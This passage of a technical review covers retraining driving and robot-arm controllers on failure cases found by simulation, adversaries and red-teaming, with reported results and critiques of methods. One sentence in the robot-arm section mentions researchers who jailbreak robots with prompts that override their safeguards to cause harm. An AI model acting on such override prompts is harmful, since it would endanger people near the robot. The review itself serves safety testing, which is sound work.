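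A conventional version of DAgger, with PDM-Lite as the expert and takeovers only after an infraction or a long standstill, reached a success rate of 66.7%, almost the same as before retraining. Yet PDM-Lite succeeds on 92% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 82% for the new expert, which has to ignore what the camera can't see. The comparison changes both the expert and the takeover rule, so their effects can't be separated. Leaving out samples from before the takeovers lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 68.0%, which suggests that SimLingo benefits from learning to prevent emergencies as well as to recover from them.

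After retraining, the controller's combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7 in one group of Fail2Drive scenarios, which includes unusual roadworks and obstacles that a car can safely pass. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the controller became too cautious near construction sites and ran out of time.

### CriticalScenes: building the danger and the escape together

DAgger needs a simulator in which the controller can drive freely and crash. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, start instead from ordinary nuScenes recordings and add the danger afterwards:

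1. Gaussian splatting rebuilds the recorded street and stores each vehicle as a separate object that the program can move.
2. The program picks a point on the car's recorded path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead, where a collision could happen. Hybrid A*, a search algorithm that considers only paths a steered car can follow, finds a route to that point for another vehicle. The program times the two vehicles to arrive together. If it finds no such route, it can leave the other vehicle standing in the way.
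3. The program then looks for an escape. Hybrid A* may find a swerve that leaves the recorded path about 25 m before the conflict and rejoins it later, or the car may be able to stop in time on its own path. A moving oncoming vehicle requires a swerve, and the program rejects the scenario if there is none.
4. The renderer produces the new camera views, and a restoration network called Fixer repairs holes and smears in them.
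5. Automatic checks and a visual inspection remove scenarios with faulty geometry or a badly drawn vehicle.

A vehicle that the recording shows only from behind would look broken when it approaches head-on. In step 2, the program therefore gives priority to vehicles that the original cameras filmed from the directions the new scenario requires.

The program made 1,060 attempts on 53 recordings and found a feasible route for the threatening vehicle in 979. Theocharous and colleagues chose 259 of those for variety and rendered them, and quality checks then removed 71, leaving 188. Rebuilding a street took about an hour, after which each further scenario took less than three minutes.

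They used 100 of the 188 scenarios for fine-tuning: 25 with crossing vehicles, 39 in which the car swerves around a vehicle ahead and 36 in which it brakes for one. These supplied 3,789 training frames, which they mixed with 4,031 from ordinary nuScenes recordings. They froze the perception layers of UniAD and SparseDrive and trained only the parts that predict motion and plan the path.

SparseDrive also needed more anchors, the template paths it chooses from and adjusts when planning. It had 18, six each for turning left, going straight and turning right. Theocharous and colleagues grouped the escape paths by shape and added three typical ones to each set, for a total of 27.

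They then ran each model 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP, which uses a different renderer. The collision rates were:

| Model | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, 27 anchors, no training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
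| SparseDrive, 27 anchors, fine-tuned | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, with improvements in all three kinds of scenario. The extra anchors alone (fourth row) made SparseDrive less safe, presumably because it had not learned when to use them, so the improvement came from the training. However, as in Seyam and colleagues' study, no version of SparseDrive had the same amount of further training on ordinary recordings alone, so the result does not show that the training had to include dangerous scenes.

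The absolute rates also depend on the test setup. Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0% for the released SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, a rate that Theocharous and colleagues reached only after fine-tuning.

SparseDrive performed best after the second of five epochs and then got worse, so Theocharous and colleagues report all its results from the second epoch. They say the peak was in closed-loop performance, and NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they report, so they may have used it to choose the epoch. If so, the 28.2% is slightly optimistic, though this could hardly explain a drop of 24 points. The decline also shows that training for too long on 100 scenarios can harm performance.

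UniAD barely improved in closed loop, although its open-loop results changed dramatically. On 20 scenarios from recordings that the fine-tuning had not used, the two planners' results three seconds ahead were:

| | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct path | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
| Planned collisions | 9.64% | 3.63% | 10.82% | 7.69% |

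By either measure, UniAD appears to have learned more. Theocharous and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that SparseDrive transferred better because its new anchors gave it ready-made evasive paths, while UniAD had to learn them by changing its weights alone. Fine-tuning SparseDrive with its original 18 anchors would have tested this directly.

Another possible reason is that UniAD was reacting badly to something in the converted scenes, such as their images or motion data. Before fine-tuning, its planned path was 7.18 m off after one second, far more than the metre or two that a swerve moves a car sideways in that time. Fine-tuning could then have removed most of the open-loop error without teaching UniAD much about avoiding collisions.

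The safer SparseDrive also drove less like the human drivers in ordinary traffic. Its distance from the recorded path at three seconds grew from 0.95 m to 1.62 m on the standard nuScenes test, and planned collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's results on that test hardly changed.

### SimScale: learning to continue from a displaced position

*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates training data on a much larger scale without searching for crashes. It starts from about 100,000 real driving scenarios. In each, the simulated car follows an altered path for four seconds, which can leave it up to 2 m to the side of its recorded position and up to 20 m ahead or behind. Other vehicles react to it according to a simple car-following model. A program then supplies the correct path for the next four seconds, and Gaussian splatting renders the camera images.

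They compared two sources for that path. The recovery method searches about 103,000 human-driven paths for the one that best leads back to where the recorded car ended up. The planner method uses PDM-Closed, a rule-based program that is given every vehicle's true position. Both methods discard paths that involve a collision, leave the road, break a traffic rule or make too little progress. This left 147,000 scenes with recovery paths and 237,000 with planner paths.

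The main test, navhard, scores planned paths in 244 difficult real scenarios and 4,164 rendered variations of them. The score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, rule violations, progress and comfort:

| Planner | Real data only | With recovery paths | With planner paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
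| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

All four planners improved with both kinds of label. The gains on navtest, a broader test with real images, were at most 2.9 points. Neither navtest nor navhard has the planner drive continuously through a scenario, so their results are weaker evidence about crashes than NeuroNCAP's. The rendered part of navhard uses Gaussian splatting, like the added training data, though scores on the part with real images rose too.

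Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage of the planner paths to their variety, since the recovery paths always lead back towards the same recording. Variety can also cause trouble for a model that outputs a single path, as LTF does. LTF's score levelled off and began to fall once there was as much simulated data as real data, while DiffusionDrive kept improving. If half the labelled paths for similar scenes pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average squared error goes straight into it. DiffusionDrive can represent both options and choose one.

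GTRS-Dense could learn from the simulated scenes without a correct path. It rates a fixed list of candidate paths, so a program can calculate the right score for each candidate to use as a label. This gave results of 46.9 and 48.0, slightly better than with planner paths. When Tian and colleagues also removed the human paths from the real data and trained on that data alone, the score fell below the original score. Score labels therefore worked best alongside human examples.

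### Mixing, freezing, filtering and repeating

Added samples make up 14% of the training mix in Seyam and colleagues' study, 48% in Theocharous and colleagues' and 75% in Zhong and colleagues'. Seyam and colleagues had only 50 attacks per planner, so a larger share would have meant repeating the same few scenes even more often. The percentages also describe different material, since almost three-quarters of Zhong and colleagues' added samples show the expert driving after it has taken over.

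Dreossi and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples they added to the training data. In the first round, adding counterexamples equal to 17% or 35% of the original data gave a precision of about 82% on new counterexamples, while 8% gave 76% and 50% gave 80%. In the second round, 50% worked best, so an engineer has to try several ratios.

Freezing layers can limit forgetting, but which layers to freeze depends on what caused the failures. UniAD and SparseDrive usually detect the vehicle they hit, so it makes sense to retrain only their planning layers. Freezing the perception layers also keeps them from adapting to flaws in the rendered images. Freezing TaxiNet's perception layers would have prevented any improvement, because its failures came from misreading the runway. Tian and colleagues trained every layer from scratch and relied on the real images in the training data to limit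 the effect of rendering flaws.

A filter for unsolvable scenarios depends on the quality of its solver. If the solver can only brake, the filter will discard scenes in which a swerve would have worked. Zhong and colleagues point out that their search may miss escapes and that some it finds may fail if other drivers react. When the search finds nothing, they keep the sample and label it with full braking. These samples make up 8.7% of their added data, and keeping them is reasonable if learning to reduce the speed of an impact is still useful. Hybrid A* may instead accept unsolvable scenes, because it ignores much of a car's physics and can propose a swerve that the tyres could not manage at that speed.

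Few studies repeat the cycle of finding failures and retraining on them, although DAgger's guarantee depends on many rounds. Dreossi and colleagues completed three rounds. Finding enough counterexamples took 6 hours in the first, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the longer searches as informal evidence that the network had become more reliable, at least for images their generator can produce. The third round raised precision on the newest counterexamples from 53% to as much as 88%, but the network that reached 88% lost one to three points on the two older sets.

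Theocharous et al. and Zhong et al. each report one round of retraining. Zhong et al.'s round took about 15 hours of data collection and three to four hours of training on four graphics processors, compared with 35 hours for the original training. A second round would therefore have been feasible and would have shown which new failures the retrained SimLingo runs into.

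## Retraining by reinforcement learning against an adversary

Reinforcement learning replaces the corrective label with a reward for how each attempt at the failure scenario turns out. If r_t is the reward at step t of scenario w, training changes the controller π to raise the expected total, called the return:

J(π, w) = E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ]

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Ignoring γ, suppose the controller earns 1 point for every 10 m of progress and loses 10 points for a crash. If it meets an oncoming van after 20 m and brakes in its lane, the van hits it and it scores 2 − 10 = −8. If it swerves and drives on for another 30 m, it scores 5. Nobody needs to specify the swerve, but the controller has to discover it by trial and error.

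Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from a state and an action. The slope, or gradient, of this prediction shows how slightly more steering or braking would change the return. The controller can therefore learn from this gradient even when the simulator provides none.

### The min-max objective

A stored failure teaches the controller little once it can handle it. An adversary that trains alongside the controller can keep supplying new failures. With θ for the controller's weights and ψ for the adversary's, the objective is

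max over θ of min over ψ of E[ J(π_θ, w) ], with w drawn from the adversary G_ψ

This is a zero-sum game, because the adversary's reward is the controller's return with the sign reversed. Training usually alternates between the two. Suppose the controller follows other cars too closely:

1. The training program freezes the controller and lets the adversary drive a nearby car in many runs. The adversary learns that braking hard in front of the tested car causes crashes.
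2. The program freezes the adversary and trains the controller against the hard braking. The controller learns to keep a longer gap.
3. In the next round, braking no longer works, so the adversary may learn to cut into the longer gap from the next lane.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of training in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated bodies such as a balancing pole and a walking figure. An adversary pushed the body with disturbance forces. On five tasks, the resulting controllers outperformed ordinarily trained ones, both when conditions differed from those in training and when no adversary was present.

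### Cycling, weak adversaries and over-caution

Ideally, training ends at a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) warns that such a point can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks. A saddle point may not exist if each side can follow only one fixed strategy.

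*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a strong, steady wind that could come from the north or the south. Suppose a drone that cannot sense the wind in advance receives these rewards:

| | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | −1 |
| Lean south | −1 | 1 |
| Stay upright | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the adversary settles on a north wind, the drone learns to lean north. The adversary switches to a south wind, the drone learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats. Staying upright is the best protection against an unknown wind, but the drone doesn't learn it because leaning always gets a higher reward against the current adversary. If each wind blows in half the runs, the average reward is 0 for leaning and 0.4 for staying upright. Training against a population of different adversaries can provide this mixture.

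The adversary can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, points out that an adversary in a zero-sum game doesn't necessarily keep improving, and the controller then overfits to a weak adversary. The study gives the adversary its own reward for making the robot fail, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

An adversary can also be too strong for the controller to learn from. The min-max objective rewards the adversary for any crash, including one that the controller could not have avoided. If every action ends in a crash, all actions have about the same return, so the controller gets almost no information about which is better.

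Unavoidable crashes can also make the controller too cautious. Suppose a car at a junction gets 0 for waiting, 1 for crossing safely and −10 for a crash. If the adversary rams a crossing car in a fraction p of runs, whatever the car does, crossing has an expected reward of

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

Once p exceeds 1/11 (about 9%), waiting has the higher expected reward. More skilful crossing can't change this, so the controller learns to stay where it is, even if this kind of ramming almost never happens in real traffic. Huang, Xu and colleagues similarly warn that the zero-sum game can produce overly conservative controllers and unstable training (*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, 2022). They relax the adversary's objective so that it creates difficult but solvable environments, and report more stable training in robot control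 and highway merging.

### CAT: choosing attacks from predicted traffic

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, avoid training an adversary by trial and error. They start from recorded traffic and use a motion-prediction network, which proposes paths that another vehicle could plausibly take. CAT then picks the path with the highest value of

P(path | traffic so far) × P(controller's path | other vehicle's path, traffic so far) × P(collision | both paths)

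The first factor favours realistic driving. The other two depend on how the current controller drives, so CAT's choice of attack changes during training. Suppose path A has a natural probability of 20% and would cause a collision in 10% of cases, while path B has a natural probability of 5% and would cause one in 60%. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so CAT picks B. If the controller learns to avoid B well enough that only 20% of cases end in a collision, B's score falls to 0.01 and CAT switches to A.

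Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on hundreds of recorded scenarios in the MetaDrive simulator and reported safer driving in both recorded and adversarial traffic. Two later studies reran CAT and compared it with replay, which is training in traffic that repeats the recorded movements. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured collision rates of 15.95% with CAT and 18.65% with replay in normal traffic, and 35.77% and 40.31% in adversarial traffic. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 16.2% with CAT and 18.2% with replay on Waymo recordings, and 20.0% and 22.2% on nuScenes. CAT's rates were two to five percentage points lower across the two studies, but in normal traffic the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

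### Scoring solvability and difficulty

Mei and colleagues try to improve on CAT with AlignADV, which removes unsolvable attacks and then concentrates training on scenarios that the current controller is likely to fail.

They test whether each attack is solvable by having a rule-based expert drive through it. The expert knows the exact future movements of all other vehicles. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The second condition excludes scenarios like the junction above, where the only safe choice is not to drive.

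The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scenario is solvable. It follows its lane and avoids collisions by braking or by accelerating away from a car behind, so a scenario that requires a swerve can count as unsolvable. It also has information about the future, so a scenario may count as solvable even if a controller that has to react to what it sees could not avoid the collision.

Mei and colleagues then retrain the path generator with direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models. Each training pair contains a solvable path τ_s and an unsolvable path τ_u for the same scene. The loss is

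−log σ( β·log[ G(τ_s)/G₀(τ_s) ] − β·log[ G(τ_u)/G₀(τ_u) ] )

G is the probability that the retrained generator gives a path, G₀ is the same probability for the original generator, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. The loss falls when the solvable path becomes more likely and the unsolvable one less likely. If all the paths for a scene are unsolvable, the preferred path in the pair is the one on which the expert gets further before it fails.

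The retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The attacks remained about as close and as varied, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after retraining. The counts correspond to 32 paths for each of the study's 480 recorded scenarios, so they probably include scenarios used in the retraining. The 4% is also a share of all candidate paths, but CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision, so unsolvable paths may be more common among the attacks it uses.

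The second part of AlignADV estimates the probability p̂ that the current controller will succeed in each scenario, without running the simulation. A prediction network receives three kinds of information:

- a "behavioural fingerprint", which is the controller's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed test situations
- the controller's current actions in up to 20 states stored from an earlier run of the scenario
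- estimates of the return from the controller's own critics and from those of two previously trained experts

The sampling weight of a scenario is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is its predicted success rate. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20% has a weight of 0.8 and comes up eight times as often as one with a rate of 90%. The program updates the weights every 25,000 training steps. The paper describes its method as "learnability-guided", but the method has no separate score for learnability. An impossible scenario would have the highest weight, so the method relies on the generator to keep such scenarios out.

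The predictor was right in 73% of cases. Of the 10% of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did. Without the fingerprint, these figures were 73% and 87.4%, so the fingerprint contributed little.

The chance that an episode creates a new attack rises from zero at the start of training to 90% halfway through. The library keeps at most five attacks per recorded scenario and deletes the oldest to make room for a new one.

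### Collision rates with AlignADV

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 Waymo scenarios of nine seconds each and tested on 98 others. The controllers received the positions and speeds of vehicles instead of camera images. The results were as follows, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Training scenarios | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
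|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 73.7% |
| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty ranking | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 74.5% |
| Solvable attacks, sampling by past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 77.1% |
| Full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 79.3% |

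The full method had the fewest collisions in both kinds of traffic. It also completed more of the route, so the drop in collisions did not come simply from driving less. In normal traffic, most of its advantage over CAT came from the sampling. Solvable attacks alone lowered the collision rate by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. With 98 test scenarios, its whole advantage over CAT is about four fewer crashes per test.

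The experiment gives little evidence that unrestricted attacks make a controller over-cautious. CAT used the original generator, yet its controller completed slightly more of the route than the one trained on replay. The low share of unsolvable paths may explain this. A generator based on ordinary traffic is already restricted, so an adversary that can drive anywhere might do more harm.

Mei and colleagues also report that the full method needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the collision rate in normal traffic below 16%. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, because CAT's rate fell below 16% only near the end of training and finished at 15.95%. The figure also excludes the simulations needed to prepare the generator and the predictor.

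### Whether the worst cases make the best training data

Ye and colleagues question the assumption that controllers learn more from riskier scenarios. They argue that a set of training scenarios should be valued by how well the controller drives afterwards, and that difficulty, realism and risk are all indirect measures of this. The value also changes during training, since a controller that cannot yet keep its lane may learn little from an aggressive cut-in.

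They measured the value directly with an evolutionary search. Each of ten candidates consisted of a controller and a description of its training traffic, including the density, speeds and gaps between vehicles. In each generation, every controller trained for 25,000 steps in its own traffic and then took the same driving test. The search recombined and mutated the traffic descriptions of the best candidates to produce the next generation, which also inherited their trained networks. The search is called Lamarckian because offspring inherit what their parents learned.

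After 12 generations, Ye and colleagues averaged the most successful traffic descriptions into a fixed programme of six stages:

| Training steps | Traffic | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense, with short gaps | Keeping the lane and controlling speed |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth, with long gaps | Gentle steering and following |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast and dense, with abrupt movements | Merging and giving way |
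| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse and slow, on complex roads | Following the road layout |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with wide safety margins | Avoiding danger early |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm, with few disturbances | Consistent driving |

The most demanding traffic comes in the middle of training, which ends with calm traffic. An adversary that keeps looking for crashes would not produce this order. Ye and colleagues then trained new controllers with the six stages and compared them with three other methods, with five training runs per method. "Curriculum" here means a conventional progression from easy to difficult scenarios.

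| Method | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Success, Waymo | Success, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.2% | 22.2% | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| Curriculum | 15.2% | 22.9% | 81.0% | 66.5% |
| CAT | 16.2% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 66.5% |
| Six stages | 13.2% | 21.9% | 85.4% | 69.2% |

The six-stage controllers had the highest success rates, but CAT had fewer collisions on nuScenes. The six-stage controllers succeeded more often there mainly because they left the road in 5.3% of runs, compared with 10.6% for CAT. The results therefore support the claim that a varied programme produces better driving overall, but are weaker evidence that it prevents more crashes than adversarial training does.

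The comparison also favours the six stages because the search that produced them used 50 nuScenes scenarios to choose the best candidates, while the other methods used only Waymo scenarios. The search took three million training steps, ten times as many as a single training run. Ye and colleagues did not train a controller on the same six stages in a different order, so the benefit could come from the mixture of traffic rather than the sequence.

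### Repairing a policy around the states where it fails

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, Graz University of Technology, 2024) replaces the adversary with a search. Its controllers learned from images of the game Super Mario Bros. and of simple grid mazes rather than roads.

A depth-first search looks for one successful run by trying actions until the character dies, then going back to an earlier point and trying another. The points on the successful run that the search went back to are called boundary states. Some continuations from a boundary state end in death and at least one leads to the goal, so every test that starts there is solvable. The test program replays the run up to a boundary state and then lets the controller act for a fixed number of steps, with a 1% chance of a random action at each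 step.

To repair the controller, the program first uses an evolutionary search to generate many variants of the successful run. It selects the parts that pass close to the failed boundary states and uses them as demonstrations. It then continues the reinforcement learning with a mixture of these demonstrations and the controller's own experience. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to one half so that the controller does not change too abruptly.

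Results on two game levels show why one round may not be enough. On level 4, the first repair fixed most of the failed tests but caused new failures elsewhere, and overall safety fell. The second repair fixed most of these too, and only one test still failed in three of the five training runs. On level 3, almost no tests failed after the first repair, but the controller died at a point the tests did not cover. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations near that point, and the second repair improved the controller's progress through the level without making it less safe.

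They also continued ordinary training of the unrepaired controller for another 15,000 episodes, giving it at least as much experience as the repaired one. The extra training did not make it safer on level 3 and may have made it less safe on level 4, so the improvement came from the repair and not just from more training. Several of the supervised driving studies could not separate these two effects.

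According to the paper's text, the share of failed tests in the grid maze fell from 16% to 0.62%. But the paper's bar chart of the same results only goes up to 3%, so the starting rate may have been 1.6% and the improvement much smaller.

### Training camera-based planners in generated worlds

Training an end-to-end planner with reinforcement learning requires a simulator that renders new camera images after every action. Reconstructed streets and video world models can both do this, though their realism is limited. World Engine (2026) reconstructs recorded events in which failures are likely.

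The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage. Most of the reinforcement learning methods it covers use group relative policy optimisation, a technique from language models. The planner makes several attempts at the same scene, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If five of eight attempts avoid a crash, the planner can learn from the difference. If all eight crash in the same way, or all succeed equally well, every score equals the average and the planner learns nothing. Unsolvable scenes therefore waste computation here too.

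The survey also suggests concentrating the feedback on key moments such as braking or a near-collision, because a single score for a whole run doesn't show which action mattered. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes another approach, DriveDPO, which compares paths directly and trains the planner to reject those that resemble human driving but are unsafe. DriveDPO uses the same preference technique as AlignADV, but applies it to the planner instead of the adversary.

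The Xiaomi Auto World Model Team describes a complete closed-loop system in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). The world model generates the camera images step by step as the planner drives. The simulator stores the positions of the car and all obstacles separately, so it does not have to detect collisions from the video. Xiaomi added simulated collisions and dangerous manoeuvres to the world model's training data to prepare it for rare events.

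The reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress, staying on the road, comfort, collisions and time to collision. A time to collision above 3 seconds costs nothing. Below that, the penalty rises steadily until it reaches 1 at 1.5 seconds, so the planner receives a warning before it crashes. Training uses proximal policy optimisation, which raises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here A is how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. This keeps a few lucky runs from changing the planner too much at once.

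Xiaomi reports a collision rate of 0.4% for its planner on 1,000 test scenes from NAVSIM, compared with 1.2% and 1.4% for two other end-to-end planners. Progress was almost the same as for the better of the two (84.5% and 84.7%), so there is no sign that Xiaomi's planner drives too cautiously. The figures are the company's own and correspond to only 4, 12 and 14 crashes. Xiaomi also redesigned the planner's output layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The training scenes came from NAVSIM recordings, so the result supports closed-loop training in general but not training against an adversary.

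Xiaomi tested the planner in the same kind of generated world it was trained in, so the planner could have benefited from learning the simulator's peculiarities. Xiaomi also ranked six versions of its planner in the simulator by dangerous lane changes and late braking, and the rankings matched those from tests with real vehicles, which is some evidence that the simulator reflects real driving. But six versions are a small sample, and the comparison does not show whether retraining in the simulator reduces crashes on the road.

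## Robot arms and vision-language-action policies

A robot arm's controller has to handle objects, and a vision-language-action policy also has to follow a written instruction. This adds new causes of failure. An arm that normally works may fail because the light or the camera position has changed, a bottle is slightly thinner than those in the training data, someone has reworded the instruction, or a worn joint moves less than the policy commanded.

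The word "failure" also has a different meaning in this research. In the driving and taxiing studies it usually meant a collision or leaving the runway. Studies of robot arms mostly mean that the robot did not complete its task, for example because it missed an object or let it slip. A task failure is not the same as a safety violation, such as hitting a person or breaking something:

| | Task completed | Task failed |
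|---|---|---|
| No safety violation | The bowl is on the plate | The arm misses the bowl and stops |
| Safety violation | The bowl is on the plate, but the arm has knocked a glass to the floor | The arm drops the bowl on someone's hand |

A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, but not how often it causes harm. Retraining can even improve success while making the robot less safe. If an arm learns to pull harder, it may open more drawers but also do more harm when a hand is in the way. The same task failure can also be harmless or dangerous depending on the object. Spilling coffee beans, as happened in the StressDream tests, is a nuisance, but spilling hot coffee could burn someone.

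### Forecasting task failures from edited photographs

Building an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new environment can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid this with RoboART, a method that forecasts a policy's success rate from edited photographs. It needs the policy, photographs from the start of ordinary runs, the success rate in ordinary conditions and a list of changes to try:

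1. An image-editing model applies a change, such as adding a person close to the table, to each photograph. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy processes the edited image o, and the program reads out φ(o), the policy's internal numerical summary of that image.
3. The program compares this summary with those of ordinary images o_i and computes an anomaly score:

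s(o) = min over i of [ 1 − φ(o)·φ(o_i) / (‖φ(o)‖‖φ(o_i)‖) ]

4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of edited images with a score above a threshold τ.

The score is 0 if the summary points in the same direction as the summary of an ordinary image. In the experiments, the program averaged the distances to several nearby images instead of using only the nearest. The threshold τ is set so that the formula predicts the correct success rate in ordinary conditions. For example, if the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, τ must flag 35% of ordinary images. If the same threshold then flags 90% of the images with a higher table, the predicted success rate is 10%.

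Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's forecasts in more than 500 runs on a real robot, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART correctly forecast that changing the table's height would lower the success rate much more than having a person nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, although it was trained on over 3,000 varied demonstrations. The rate stayed roughly constant when a person stood close to the table.

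They then collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst forecasts and fine-tuned a policy on these and its earlier data. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in conditions for which they had collected no new data. The final success rate can still be low after such a rise if the starting rate was low. For example, a sevenfold rise from 5% reaches only 35%.

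The forecast assumes that the policy fails on images that are unusual for it. Because RoboART uses only images from the start of a run, it cannot detect problems that develop later, such as a slipping grasp. An average error of 19 points is small enough to help decide where to collect data, but too large to certify a policy for use. In the test with the person, the policy succeeded about as often as before, but the success rate does not show whether the arm kept a safe distance.

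### Changing the instruction, the scene or the object

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and Abhangi, 2024) searches over instructions. According to Majumdar and colleagues, this work measures how well a policy handles new instructions, and all its tests were in simulation. For example, a policy that can "put the bowl on the plate" might pick up the wrong object when asked to "set the dish down on the plate", which is a task failure. Researchers who "jailbreak" robots instead look for prompts that override a robot's safeguards and make it do harm. In that case, the robot may carry out the instruction perfectly and still commit a safety violation.

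*RoboMD* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that changes the scene around a robot and receives a reward when the robot's policy fails at its task. This resembles adaptive stress testing, except that the agent changes the scene instead of driving another car. The agent searches the embedding space of a vision-language model, where similar conditions lie close together. If a policy fails with a red tablecloth, the agent can therefore predict that it may also fail with a similar shade that has not been tried. The paper reports that RoboMD diagnoses failures more accurately than vision-language models alone or other reinforcement learning methods.

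The shape of an object affects both what the robot sees and what happens when it touches the object. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for small changes of shape that make a policy fail. Their method needs a 3D model of the object, the policy and a simulator that reports the success rate. It treats the policy as a black box:

1. A vision-language model looks at the object from four sides and suggests which surface points to move. Other points stay fixed.
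2. The program draws random displacements for the movable points and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.
3. The simulator runs the policy on each new shape from many random starting positions.
4. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves a random subset of their points again and repeats the test.

Changing only some of the points lets the search refine one detail, such as the curve of a contact surface, without distorting the whole object. An optional limit on the average displacement keeps the shape close to the original. The vision-language model chose poor points on some industrial parts, such as USB connectors, so a person can choose the points instead.

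Goel and colleagues tested grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers. They call a failure "catastrophic" if a new shape cuts the success rate by more than half, whether or not the failure causes harm. On a real arm, the shapes found in simulation lowered success from 90% to as little as 22.5%. In one case, a slightly altered plug twisted in the gripper when it touched the socket.

Fine-tuning with proximal policy optimisation on a single altered shape raised success on that shape by up to 60 percentage points in simulation, without making the policy worse on the original object. On the real arm, success recovered to as much as 90%. These results show that the task was possible with at least some of the altered objects. But they come from the shapes the policy trained on, so they don't show whether it could handle an unfamiliar plug.

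### When the arm does not move as commanded

Even a policy that sees and plans correctly can fail if the arm does not carry out its commands accurately. Earlier robustness tests simulated this by adding random noise to the commands. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, introduce RoboStress, a simulation benchmark that models four physical causes in each joint:

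- friction, which is strongest near zero speed, so small movements can stall
- errors in compensating for gravity, which depend on the arm's pose and load
- backlash, the play between gears that lets the motor turn without moving the arm after a change of direction
- compliance, the bending of a joint under load, which can make the arm lag or oscillate

Backlash and compliance depend on earlier movements as well as the current command, and independent random noise does not reproduce this dependence. RoboStress combines the four effects into seven fixed scenarios, so it measures weaknesses but does not search for new ones.

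Lee and colleagues also propose a policy that corrects itself during use. Joint sensors measure the movement Δx that the arm makes after a command a. The difference is the residual η = Δx − a, and the new training target is

a_target = a − η

If the policy commands 10 mm and the arm moves 7 mm, η is −3 mm and the target is 13 mm. While the robot works, the program trains a small set of added weights towards such targets and leaves the original network unchanged. This training needs no reward or human labels.

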